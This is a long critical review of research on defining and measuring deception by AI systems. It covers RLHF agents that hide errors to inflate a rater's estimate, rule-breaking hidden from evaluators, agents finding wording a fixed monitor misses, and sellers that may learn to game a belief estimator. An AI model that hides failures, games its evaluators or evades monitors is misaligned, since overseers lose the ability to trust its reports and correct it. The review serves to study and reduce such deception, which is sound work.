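The two measures can classify the same agent in opposite ways. When CUDA has a 50% chance of working, the agent that hides its errors has a true return of 3, compared with 0 if there were no agent and nothing happened. By the logic of the listener's loss, the rater is 3 better off with the agent, so the agent counts as altruistic. By Lang and colleagues' definitions it is deceptive, because it makes the rater believe the return is 4.5, and its true return is lower than the 3.5 an open agent would have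 achieved.

A large gap doesn't imply a bad policy either. In one of the paper's examples, the rater overrates the best action because they confuse it with something more valuable. An agent that takes this action shows no deceptive inflation, because its own policy is the reference against which inflation is measured.

### Modelling what the rater cannot see

Lang and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows how the rater forms beliefs could learn the reward by looking for a return function that explains the rater's choices given what the rater believed, rather than what actually happened.

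They tested this in small simulations of the CUDA task and a similar one in which the agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy package. A successful normal installation of NumPy leaves nothing in the log. The agent can also produce a long log that proves success, but the rater dislikes such logs. The penalty r was 1 in both tasks.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief when the log omits the second package | Standard training | Training that models the belief | Truly best |
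|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% likely to be a hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Show errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% likely to be a hidden failure | Show errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% likely to be a quiet success | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% likely to be a quiet success | Install with a long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard training failed in all four cases, and modelling the rater's belief fixed three of them. This evidence is limited because the rater was a program, the learning software had the rater's exact beliefs and choice probabilities, and the authors attribute the success in the second row to luck.

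The third row also shows a weakness in the definitions, which can count an agent as overjustifying when it has justified nothing and given the rater no information. The standard agent skips NumPy because the rater will probably assume that it installed the package. The paper's table marks this as both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Overjustification applies because a quiet installation would sometimes have led the rater to underestimate the agent, by 0.25 on average, and the rater never underestimates an agent that never installs NumPy.

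The first row fails because the rater's choices don't contain enough information. A successful CUDA installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the choices reveal only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater considers them equally likely, a value of 10 for each fits the choices as well as 0 for success without suppression and 20 for success with it. An agent trained on the second pair of values will suppress errors.

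Lang and colleagues call this remaining uncertainty the *ambiguity*. It consists of every function G′ that some reward function could produce and for which

Σ_τ B(τ | o) × G′(τ) = 0 for every observation sequence o

Adding such a function to the true return doesn't change the rater's choices. If the only such function is zero everywhere, as in the NumPy task, the choices determine the return up to a constant, and sufficiently small errors in modelling the rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. Otherwise, even a perfect model of the rater may not help. In one of the paper's examples, some return functions that fit the choices lead to worse policies than standard training does.

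### From sequences to features

People don't form probability distributions over every possible sequence of events, and nobody could write one down for a complex task. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes the rater's belief by the strength of certain *features*, such as "the robot is holding the ball". Each feature has a fixed value to the rater, and the return is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. If a rater praises a robot whose hand is only in front of the ball, the developer can attribute the praise to holding the ball, provided the developer knows that the rater thought the robot was holding it.

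In Lang and Forré's framework, the ambiguity disappears if the feature strengths of every possible sequence are a weighted sum of the strengths that the rater believes in after various observations. They call such a model *complete*.

The CUDA task becomes complete if the developer assumes that the rater values a successful installation equally whether or not the agent suppressed errors. The four features are then drivers installed, CUDA installed, open failure and hidden failure. Lang and Forré assume that the rater can state apparent returns as numbers. With h = 0.5, the rater scores an empty log at −3, which is half the value of a hidden failure, so a hidden failure is worth −6. A log showing only the drivers scores −2, so the drivers are worth −2 + 3 = 1. A full success scores 11, so CUDA is worth 10. An error without drivers scores −5, which is the value of an open failure. The developer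 has now recovered all four values, and an agent trained on them will show its errors.

The result still depends on the developer's estimate of h. If the developer puts it at 0.7 instead of 0.5, a hidden failure seems to be worth −3 / 0.7 ≈ −4.3. That is better than an open failure, so the agent learns to hide errors after all.

Lang and Forré don't expect developers to know the rater's features exactly. A model with different features is enough if a linear map converts its features into the rater's in a way that fits the rater's beliefs about each observation. They say such a model *covers* the true one, and suggest building it from the internal representations of a large pretrained model. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test this.

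### Showing a monitor the whole record

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that hand-specified belief models don't transfer to open-ended tasks. They restate the earlier result as an inequality. If a worse policy looks best, its evaluation error must exceed that of the truly best policy by at least the difference in their true returns. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 but gains 1.5 from misjudgement.

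The paper tests three small language models trained on tasks where the reward depended mainly on the visible outcome. In a question-answering task, all three went from using a forbidden source of correct answers in under 1% of cases to using it in nearly 100%. This shows that such training can strongly encourage hidden rule-breaking, but it is weaker evidence about false beliefs, since the models passed off the answers as ordinary search results in only about 5% to 15% of cases. In a role-playing task, the rate of deception, as judged by another language model, rose slightly for one model and fell for the other two. The paper's figures therefore don't support its claim that this training drives deception to nearly 100% in every task.

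As a remedy, Li and colleagues train a second language model as a monitor, which reads the full record of what the agent did and cites evidence of deception. A third model checks the accusation, and the agent loses reward if the check supports it. With this monitor, use of the forbidden source fell to about zero, and the deception rate in the role-playing task fell to between 6% and 9%. A fixed monitor did much worse, partly because the agents found wording that it didn't catch.

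This approach supplies the information the rater lacked, so it doesn't have to model the rater's beliefs. It can work only where a complete record exists and the third model can tell a sound accusation from a false one.

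## Whether deception requires intent

The formula for the listener's loss does not include the speaker's beliefs or aims. Suppose the tenant asks an inspector about the faulty house instead of the landlord. The inspector earns a flat fee and reports honestly. She never reports a fault in a sound house, but she misses one fault in ten, including this one. When she calls the house sound, the naive tenant believes her, rents it and loses 10 a month, the same amount as after the landlord's lie.

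Averaging doesn't distinguish the inspector from a liar. By listening to her, the tenant loses an average of 1 a month over the faulty houses, but gains 0.4 × 10 − 0.06 × 10 = 3.4 a month over all houses. A landlord who knowingly lies about one faulty house in ten sends the same messages with the same probabilities, so both averages are the same for him. Any measure that uses only the states, the messages and what happens to the listener will be the same for both.

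Abdulhai and colleagues don't address speakers who are mistaken about the state, as real advisers often are, because the speaker in their model always observes it.

The opposite problem arises when a speaker tries to deceive and fails. If the tenant ignores the landlord's lie and doesn't rent the house, the loss is 0. Or suppose the landlord thinks his house is faulty, not knowing that the last tenant repaired it, and calls it sound to get the rent. The statement is true, the tenant gains 10 a month, and the landlord counts as altruistic.

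A score of 0 for the ignored lie is defensible, because in ordinary English someone who tries to deceive and fails has not deceived anyone. But anyone deciding whether to deal with this landlord again would want to know about the attempt.

### A definition without a speaker's mind

Francis Rhys Ward and his co-authors have developed a definition that takes account of what the speaker believes and intends. They started with one that didn't, because attributing beliefs and intentions to artificial agents is contentious. For Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, a speaker in equilibrium has an incentive to deceive a listener about a fact if, roughly:

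- the speaker's policy affects the listener's decision
- it would not affect that decision if the listener could observe the fact
- the listener acts differently from how it would act if it could observe the fact.

The baseline is therefore a fully informed listener. The paper proves that a truthful policy is best for the listener if the listener responds optimally and the speaker affects the listener's reward only through the listener's decision. The nutritionist who gets a patient to exercise by exaggerating the benefits is not a counterexample, because that patient doesn't respond optimally to the truth.

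Under this definition, a system can have an incentive to deceive even when the deception is only a side effect. In one example, an AI system is rewarded only for accurately predicting whether a diamond is in a vault. It gives coordinates so precise that the human overseer can't understand them and learns nothing. The system gains nothing from the overseer's ignorance, yet by this definition it has an incentive to deceive. So does a system that tries to prevent a missile launch by withholding an intelligence report it has not read.

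Ward and colleagues consider this broad definition useful where safety requires strong guarantees. They also note that many philosophers regard deceit as intentional, but they leave adding an intent requirement for later work.

### Belief and intention as behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) adopts a philosophical definition, under which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not hold.

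A *structural causal game* is a graph with three kinds of variables. In the rental example, the condition of the house is a *chance variable*, the landlord's statement and the tenant's choice are *decision variables*, and what each of them earns is a *utility variable*. Solid arrows show which variables depend on which, and dotted arrows show what an agent observes before deciding. One dotted arrow runs from the condition of the house to the landlord's statement, and another from the statement to the tenant's choice. No arrow runs from the condition to the tenant's choice, because the tenant can't see the fault. An analyst can add or remove arrows to work out what the agents would have done in other circumstances.

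The definitions rely on such comparisons:

- *Belief*: an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false.
- *Intention*: an agent intends to influence something if that influence was its reason for acting as it did. If the effect had already been secured, the agent would have chosen differently.
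- *Deception*: a speaker deceives a listener about a proposition if the speaker intends to bring about the listener's decision, the listener believes the proposition although it is false, and the speaker does not believe it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses essentially the same definitions, which it credits to *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (Ward, Toni, Belardinelli and Everitt), published later that year.

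### The war game

Both papers illustrate the definition with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. A target sees what the signaller does and then decides whether to attack.

The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak. In one equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats.

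Suppose the signaller is weak.

- *The target's belief.* The target does not attack. It would have done the same had it known that the signaller was strong, and it would have attacked had it known that the signaller was weak. It therefore believes that the signaller is strong, which is false.
- *The signaller's intention.* Defending earns the signaller 2. Retreating would earn it 1, because the target would attack. If the target were certain not to attack, retreating would earn 3. The signaller therefore defends in order to prevent an attack.
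- *The signaller's belief.* The signaller would defend whether it was strong or weak. Since its action doesn't depend on its strength, it does not believe that it is strong.

All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target, but the target's loss is 0. Because the signaller always defends, defending reveals nothing about its strength. The target's probability for "strong" therefore stays at its prior of 0.9, at which it wouldn't have attacked anyway. Ward and colleagues reach a different verdict because they compare this signaller with an honest one, which would have retreated and let the target earn 1. The disagreement is as much about the baseline as about intent.

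Under this definition, honest mistakes are not deception. A tennis umpire who sees the ball correctly 99% of the time may still call an out ball in. The player ends up with a false belief, but the umpire shares it, so there is no deception. The same reasoning applies to the house inspector, and to a submarine crew that sends another submarine the correct position of a minefield over a noisy channel. The senders intend to influence the other submarine's course, but not to give its crew a false belief.

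### Problems with the behavioural tests

Under these definitions, an agent either believes something or doesn't. Suppose the landlord of the faulty house says nothing about its condition but cuts the rent by 3 a month. The tenant still gives "sound" a probability of 0.4, but now expects −2 + 3 = +1 a month, and so rents the house. The tenant would also have rented a house they knew to be sound, and would have refused one they knew to be faulty. The tenant therefore counts as believing that the house is sound, even though they give this a probability of only 0.4.

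The landlord cut the rent to get the tenant to take the house, and would have done so whatever state it was in. All three conditions hold, so the rent cut counts as deception under the definition, even though it did not change the tenant's belief about the house. The definition must also require that the speaker's signal affected the belief.

A landlord who would call any house sound may sincerely think that this one is sound. His statement doesn't depend on the house's condition, so by the behavioural test he doesn't believe it. If the house turns out to have a fault, he counts as a deceiver. That is harsh if he was sure the house was sound, though he would have said the same thing if he had known about the fault.

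Ward and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour may not reveal an agent's beliefs and intentions, and that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise.

In a follow-up paper, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, refine the definition of intention. Suppose an agent follows policy π but could have followed π′. It intends a set of outcomes Y if

average utility under π ≤ average utility under π′, with Y held at the values it takes under π

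and no smaller set would do. The authors give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If the money were coming anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were going to be destroyed anyway, he would still want the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

For the landlord, π is calling every house sound and π′ is telling the truth. If the tenant were certain to rent, the landlord would earn the same rent either way. He therefore lies to get the tenant to rent.

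Intention in this sense depends on what the agent expects its action to do, not on whether the action succeeds. A robot surgeon that operates on a patient with a poor chance of survival intends to save the patient, even if the patient dies. An analyst can therefore record the landlord's ignored lie as attempted deception, although it doesn't meet the full definition.

Ward and colleagues also show how to look for intentions without knowing an agent's goals. The analyst guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent changes its behaviour. In the video game CoinRun, researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they put a coin in front of the agent, it still headed for the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in various places did change course.

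The test worked less well on GPT-4, a language model from 2023. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive when a user asked it to, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive. By the test's literal standard, GPT-4 had translated the text so that the user would learn how to make it. But adding a sentence to a prompt is a crude way to guarantee one outcome, because the sentence can change other things too. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or the extra words may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm.

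### Training without deception

Sahbane and colleagues compared two ways to stop a learning agent from becoming deceptive. One, *path-specific objectives*, removes the causal link from the speaker's decision to the listener's decision during training, so that the speaker can't learn to influence the listener.

The second, *shielding*, starts from a policy known to be honest. When the learner finds a better policy, a program checks it for deception in every possible situation, and the learner adopts it only if the program finds none.

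In the war game, both methods produced the best honest policy, while an unrestricted learner became deceptive. In a second game, the speaker sees a number (0, 1 or 2) that the listener has to guess. The speaker usually gains when the listener guesses correctly, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong guess. An unrestricted speaker lies in those cases, so a listener who follows its advice is right 90% of the time.

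Removing the arrow prevented deception, but the speaker learned nothing because it could earn a reward only by influencing the listener. Without useful messages, the listener is right only a third of the time, which is much worse than it would do with a speaker that occasionally lies. Shielding worked better, producing an honest speaker whose advice was always right.

Each game in these toy experiments had one step and a fixed listener policy, and the program could check every situation. No one could do that for a language model in open conversation. The monitor that Li and colleagues trained in 2026 has a similar purpose, but it evaluates the agent's record instead.

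### Benefit instead of intention

Fallis and Lewis point out that requiring intent would rule out much animal deception, since fireflies and butterflies have simply evolved to mislead. Biologists and philosophers who want to include these animals often require instead that the sender benefit from the misleading signal.

*Maybe Lying Can't Exist* interprets benefit mechanically, meaning that whatever earns a reward happens more often. The benefit then explains why a signal keeps misleading its receivers, which distinguishes deception from an accident even when no agent has desires or intentions.

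This condition can't help if the signal doesn't count as misleading. Fallis and Lewis argued that a predatory firefly's mating signal stops being deceptive once its prey have adapted to it. Their later paper, *Animal deception and the content of signals*, proposes a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead and deceive the receiver.

The survey *AI Deception* also requires a benefit to the speaker, though a potential one is enough. It adds that the listener's action must be reasonable given what the listener believes, and that this belief must differ from the speaker's.

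The survey's definition compares the listener's belief with the speaker's belief rather than with the truth. The inspector is therefore not deceptive, because she and the tenant agree. The landlord is deceptive even though he unknowingly told the truth about a repaired house, because he thought it was faulty and profited when the tenant thought otherwise. The definition avoids intentions, but an analyst who applies it still has to know what the speaker believes.

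The survey lists three signs that a signal is a strategy rather than an error: it becomes more likely as it becomes more useful to the speaker, it recurs in similar situations, and it changes what the listener believes and does. A language model that invents one citation and happens to impress a user has made an error, but one that consistently uses invented citations to win users' trust meets the criteria for deception, whether or not it intends anything. The survey also raises doubts about whether a model's written reasoning is reliable evidence of its intentions.

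Some philosophers define deception by the function of a behaviour instead of its benefit. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, define deceptive states as those whose function is to cause misinformation. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends this approach to people. On this account, people can deceive without intending to if the function of their behaviour is to mislead. The account can also count a prankster as deceptive even if the prankster gains nothing.

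### A speaker trained by reward

Suppose a developer trains a program to describe houses to naive tenants and rewards it whenever a tenant rents. At first the program misses one fault in ten by accident. Tenants rent when it misses a fault but not when it reports one. Training therefore makes the misses more frequent until the program calls every house sound, which doesn't require the program to plan anything.

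The program meets the benefit condition, because it misleads tenants and training reinforced the behaviour for that reason. It may not meet the intention condition. If the program has information that a tenant has already signed a binding lease and still calls the house sound, its behaviour is more like a habit than a means of letting the house. Training can reward an agent for an outcome that the agent does not pursue, as happened with the first CoinRun agent, which was rewarded for reaching the coin but did not pursue it.

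The two conditions have different practical uses. If the benefit condition holds, the developer knows that the reward is at fault and should change it. The intention condition helps to predict what the program will do in new situations. A program that lies in order to rent out houses may find a new lie when tenants stop believing the old one, while a program that lies out of habit will probably repeat the same lie.

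### The case for measuring effects

Defenders of effect-based measures can reply that measuring the listener's loss doesn't require access to the speaker's mind, and that a developer can minimise that loss directly. Deceptive inflation, as Lang and colleagues define it, has the same advantage. The inspector's mistake also harms the tenant as much as the landlord's lie does, so a developer has good reason to reduce both.

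This is a strong argument for using such measures in training, but a weaker one for calling what they measure "deception". *AI Deception* recommends better data and calibration for errors, and adversarial testing and causal analysis for deception. A developer can't tell which of these to use from a score that combines errors and deception. The score also misses a lie that fails on the listener used in training but might work on a more trusting one later. The analyst still has to know, or estimate, what is in the listener's mind.

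The table compares the three approaches. Under the benefit approach, a deceptive signal must make the listener's beliefs less accurate and persist because it benefits the speaker.

| Case | Listener's loss, compared with the prior | Intentional deception (Ward and colleagues, 2023) | Systematic benefit to the speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The landlord lies about a faulty house, and a tenant with a prior of 0.4 rents it | Deceptive | Deceptive | Deceptive |
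| An honest inspector on a flat fee misses the fault | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| The landlord lies, but the tenant ignores him and stays away | Neutral | Not deceptive, though he intended to let the house | Not deceptive |
| The landlord wrongly thinks the house is faulty and calls it sound | Altruistic | Not deceptive | Not deceptive |
| The landlord lies to a tenant with a prior of 0.6, who would have rented anyway | Neutral | Deceptive | Deceptive compared with admitting the fault, but not with silence |
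| A trained program calls a faulty house sound out of habit | Deceptive | Not deceptive | Deceptive |

Defining deception by the listener's loss alone counts honest mistakes as deception, and the simplest fix, requiring the speaker to gain as well, doesn't exclude all of them. It excludes an honest mistake by a property inspector on a flat fee, who gains nothing from it. If she earned a commission on each let, the same mistake would benefit her and count as deceptive, but a gain in one case doesn't show that she made the mistake because of it. Skyrms's account already requires the sender to benefit, yet Martínez found perfectly cooperative signalling that it classifies as deceptive.

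A better method is to change how the speaker is paid. Suppose the inspector misses 10% of faults on a flat fee and 30% on commission, with nothing else changed. On commission, she costs the naive tenant an average of 3 a month on faulty houses. Errors she would have made anyway account for 1 of this, and the commission accounts for the other 2.

This is close to the test for intention, because guaranteeing that the tenant will rent and paying the inspector the same whether or not the tenant rents both remove her stake in the tenant's decision. If she adapts quickly, the two tests should agree. A trained program may not adapt, so the developer would have to retrain it with a flat reward to see how much of the harm came from the incentive. The combined measure would still not count a lie that the tenant ignores or a statement that is accidentally true, because the tenant loses nothing in either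 case.

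## Tests against human judgement and use in training

Abdulhai and her co-authors compared their measures with human ratings in 2024 and again in 2025. In the 2025 study, they also used one of the measures to train a language model to mislead less.

### Fifty people and three scenarios

In the 2024 study, Abdulhai and colleagues showed 50 people exchanges from a house sale, a nutritionist's consultation and small talk between two colleagues. Each person rated ten exchanges of each kind for deceptiveness from 1 to 5, giving 1,500 ratings. The formal model chose the speaker's actions, and a language model turned them into ordinary sentences. The researchers correlated the ratings with the listener's loss under task reward, under belief reward and under a combination of the two. They also asked three language models to rate the exchanges.

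| Correlation of the human ratings with | House sale | Nutritionist | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under task reward | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Loss under belief reward | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Both losses combined | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4's ratings | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| LLaMa's ratings | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Google Bard's ratings | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Belief reward matched the ratings better than task reward in every scenario, so these raters seem to have cared more about what the speaker did to the listener's beliefs than about what the listener lost. But the combined score explains only about 14% of the variation in the nutrition ratings (0.37 squared). Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that raters were unsure how the listener would take the messages. Raters may also disagree about whether a lie told for a patient's own good is deceptive.

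The authors take the higher correlations for the combination as confirmation that both kinds of reward matter. But they found the weights by regression, and a least-squares regression can always give task reward a weight of zero, so the combination cannot correlate less well than belief reward alone with the ratings used to fit it. Adding any second variable, even a random one, would usually raise the correlation slightly. They do not report the weights or mention a test on new ratings.

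In the housing scenario, combining the two variables raised the share of variation explained from 45% to 49%. Whether that gain is real depends on how much independent data the researchers had. With 500 independent ratings, a useless second variable would add only about 0.1 percentage points, so the gain would be real. If everyone saw the same ten exchanges and the researchers correlated average ratings, a useless variable would add about 7 points on average, which is more than the actual gain. It is unclear from the paper which case is closer to what the researchers did.

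The language models' poor results are also hard to interpret. The formula used actions that the formal model had produced, while the language models presumably had only the text. Two of the three systems were weaker than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

### Sixty dialogues and five measures

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* studies conversations between language models in four tasks: the house showing, the nutritionist's advice, a request for a charitable donation and the bargaining game Deal or No Deal. Twenty annotators recruited online rated 15 dialogues from each task, 60 in all, again on a scale from 1 to 5.

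| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Deception rating | 0.584 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 |
| Deception count | 0.672 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |

Both measures of the listener's beliefs scored higher than the three in which a language model judges the speaker's words, which agrees with the 2024 result. The order of the top two is much less certain. If the 60 dialogues are independent, their 95% intervals overlap, at about 0.67 to 0.87 for belief misalignment and 0.60 to 0.84 for deceptive regret. A paired test could be more precise, since both scores come from the same dialogues, but the paper reports neither a test nor a measure of agreement between annotators.

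The strong result for deceptive regret is surprising, because that measure gives the same score to a lie and an equally influential truth. The most likely explanation is that few speakers in the annotated dialogues corrected a badly misinformed listener. If most large changes in belief are away from the truth, the size of a change is a good indicator of deception. A sample with more honest and informative speakers would show the difference between the two measures more clearly.

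The comparison with the language-model judge is also not exact, because the judge's two counts are about intent and the belief measures are about effects. The prompt for the deception count is "Does this response intend to deceive the other agent?", and the prompt for the falsehood count includes the phrase "deliberately false information". Someone who gives an inaccurate answer in good faith should score zero on both counts but could score highly on the belief measures.

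### Reading beliefs with a language model

For the belief measures, a language model estimates the listener's belief about each feature before the speaker's first utterance and after each utterance.

Random errors in these guesses do limited damage to an average. Suppose the estimator misreads each of five yes-or-no beliefs with probability 0.1. If d is the true number of wrong beliefs, the measured number averages

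0.5 + 0.8 × d

Subtracting the starting distance from the final one cancels the 0.5, so a real change looks only a fifth smaller than it is. In a single dialogue, however, the noise in that difference has a standard deviation of about 0.95 beliefs, as large as the effect of planting one false belief. This noise matters for a study of 60 dialogues and for training, where each dialogue gets its own score.

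In the nutrition dialogue discussed earlier, the estimator seems to have treated what the patient wanted as what the patient believed. If an estimator makes this error systematically, the error won't average out, and a speaker's score will depend partly on how stubborn the listener is.

It is also unclear whether the estimator knows the truth. The main text describes a separate model for the listener's beliefs, but in the appendix the judge, which has the true facts, estimates them. A reader who knows that the street is noisy may find it harder to see that the buyer has just concluded it is quiet.

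The human ratings test the estimator only indirectly, because the annotators rated deceptiveness rather than the listener's beliefs. The researchers could easily test it directly by putting people in the listener's place, asking them what they believe after each message, and comparing their answers with the estimator's.

### What the scores say about the models

The study covered eight models: GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Mistral instruction model, both from 2023, and GPT-4o mini, Gemma 2 27B and four versions of Llama 3.1, all from 2024. It describes them as state of the art, though they were already somewhat dated in October 2025. *Deception in Dialogue*, the 2026 conference version, reports the same headline figures in its abstract. These figures are evidence about the eight models tested, but a poor guide to the much more capable models of 2026.

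The abstract reports deceptive behaviour in about 26% of dialogue turns, which matches the average deception count over the four tasks, 0.263, measured as a share of utterances. The eight models' average belief misalignment was 0.41 when they had no instruction to deceive. This second figure isn't a share of utterances, so it doesn't mean that the models deceived 41% of the time.

The 0.41 is hard to interpret because the paper rescales its scores to run from 0 to 1 without stating the rule. It reports that raw scores in the housing task generally ranged from −1 to 0.5. If the rescaling was linear, a listener whose beliefs ended up as far from the truth as before would score 0.67. The housing average of 0.42 would then correspond to a raw score of −0.37, and the average buyer would have come away better informed.

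The reported scores may have been calculated differently, however. On their project page, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues describe the measure as the discrepancy between the listener's beliefs and the truth over all time steps and features, and don't mention subtracting the starting distance. One of the paper's extra examples fits that description better than it fits the formula. A laptop salesman leaves a customer wrong about three of five features after seven replies, and the reported score is 0.6, or 3/5. The unscaled formula can't give more than 3/7, or about 0.43. If the tables used the project page's version, 0.41 would mean that listeners were wrong about roughly two in five features, including any they had wrong before the speaker said anything.

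Neither reading justifies calling the score a rate of deception, but the abstract says that models trained with human feedback deceive "at a rate of 43% on average". The project page describes this as 43% "away from the truth". The scores in the paper's table average 0.41 for the six instruction-tuned models and 0.43 for the two untuned ones.

Comparisons between models are safer because the same scale affects both models. The two Llama models come in untuned and instruction-tuned versions, which helps isolate the effect of tuning.

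| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, untuned → tuned | Llama 3.1 70B, untuned → tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.20 → 0.67 |
| Nutrition | 0.44 → 0.13 | 0.52 → 0.33 |
| Charity | 0.66 → 0.50 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.33 → 0.16 | 0.31 → 0.31 |

The authors conclude that tuning reduces deception in cooperative tasks but often increases it in strategic ones, such as the house sale and Deal or No Deal. The house sale results support this, but in Deal or No Deal tuning halved the smaller model's score and left the larger one's unchanged. The authors also note that an untuned model may mislead a buyer less only because it is bad at selling houses.

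### Telling a model to lie

A good measure of deception should score a speaker higher when it is told to lie than when it is told to be honest. The researchers ran both conditions, with prompts such as "Lie to the buyer about the features of the house" and "Be honest to the buyer". Their appendix allows 31 comparisons of the two.

| Task | Lying instruction scored higher | Lying instruction scored lower | Equal |
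|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Nutrition | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Charity | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Deal or No Deal | 5 | 2 | 0 |

That makes 16 results in the expected direction and 13 in the opposite direction, which is little better than chance. In the housing task, the tuned 70B model scored 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest.

The paper suggests that safety training made some models resist the instruction to lie, and that models told to be truthful overcompensated with caveats. The first explanation is plausible, since a model that refuses to lie may well give the buyer accurate information. But it would be remarkable if prompts to be honest misled listeners more than prompts to lie, and a fault in the belief estimates seems at least as likely. The number of falsehoods the judge found in the same dialogues would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper doesn't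 break it down by instruction.

This result deserves more weight than it gets, because the comparisons come from a much larger collection than the 60 dialogues behind the 0.788 correlation. They also test the measure on the one difference that the researchers controlled.

### Training with a deception penalty

The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play the seller in the housing task. They used about 9,700 examples for training and kept 2,400 for evaluation. The training went as follows:

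1. The model learns to predict the next line of existing dialogues. This is *supervised fine-tuning*.
2. It then plays the seller against a simulated buyer, choosing each utterance in the light of the conversation so far.
3. When the conversation ends, the estimator's readings of the buyer's beliefs give a belief misalignment score.
4. The program turns this into a reward, which can be the task reward, a penalty for misalignment, or both.
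5. A learning algorithm makes the utterances in well-rewarded conversations more likely, and the cycle repeats.

"Multi-turn" means that the reward depends on the whole conversation, so a seller can learn that an evasive second answer reduced its reward even if the buyer drew the wrong conclusion only after the fifth. The most successful algorithm was *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO), which limits how much each update can change the model. The researchers also tried REINFORCE, a simpler method of the same kind, and KTO, which learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable.

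| Seller | Task reward | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned Llama | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, filtered | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, task reward only | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| KTO, misalignment penalty only | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| REINFORCE, misalignment penalty | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| PPO, misalignment penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

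The main result is that misalignment fell from 0.49 in the instruction-tuned model to 0.11 after PPO, a reduction of 77.6%. Compared with the model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the stage just before PPO, the reduction is 70%. Both percentages assume that a score of 0 means no deception. If 0 stands for the most informative dialogue in the sample, percentage reductions aren't meaningful, for the same reason that 20°C isn't twice as warm as 10°C. Misalignment fell in either case.

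The authors claim that it came "without significant sacrifice to task performance", but the average task reward fell by about a quarter, from 0.53 to 0.40. The standard deviations, 0.21 and 0.26, measure how much individual dialogues vary, not how uncertain the averages are. With only 100 dialogues for each model, the difference of 0.13 would be nearly four standard errors. With all 2,400, it would be about 19.

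Honesty might explain some of the loss. The house never has everything the buyer wants, so a truthful seller should get fewer visits, which would lower the task reward if that reward is the seller's. The paper doesn't make clear whether it is. But in the table, KTO with task reward alone also ended at 0.40, even though it had no penalty for misleading anyone. Something in the training procedure may therefore have made the models worse at the task whatever the target was. The PPO row appears to use the penalty alone, and there is no row for PPO with both rewards, the combination that the method section describes.

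Filtered supervised training seems to deserve more emphasis than the paper gives it. The paper doesn't explain the filter, but presumably the researchers kept the dialogues with low misalignment. This training cut the misalignment score from 0.49 to 0.25 and reduced task reward by only 0.01. PPO cut the misalignment score by a further 0.14 but reduced task reward by another 0.12. A developer who needs the seller to perform its task well might reasonably choose filtered training, which is also simpler.

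### Satisfying the estimator

A speaker trained against an estimator of beliefs can improve its score by informing the listener or by exploiting the estimator's errors. The reported results can't show which of these happened, because the same measure was used for both the training penalty and the final evaluation.

The easiest loophole is for the seller to lie about something other than the five features the score covers, which works even if the estimator makes no mistakes. Suppose a landlord is penalised only for a tenant's false beliefs about whether a house is sound. The landlord admits that it is faulty, but falsely adds that the council will repair it for free next week. The tenant's belief about the fault is accurate, so the landlord scores well, but the tenant rents the house and regrets it.

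The seller might also have learned very little about honesty in general. The count of possible configurations of the housing task includes different buyer preferences, seller styles and seller messages, but not different houses. If every training dialogue was about the same small house on a noisy street, the seller could get a low score by learning to recite that description, and it might recite it even when the house is large and the street is quiet.

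The trained seller may have learned wording that its evaluator misses, as the agents that Li and colleagues trained did with a fixed monitor. To rule this out, the researchers could score the seller's dialogues with a different estimator, add features to the house that the penalty doesn't cover, and have people play the buyer. The published training results include only task reward and belief misalignment, not human ratings of the trained models.

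*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu et al., 2026) reports that simulated long interactions contain "chains of deception" that single-turn tests can't reveal. This supports training on whole conversations, but it doesn't support this particular penalty.

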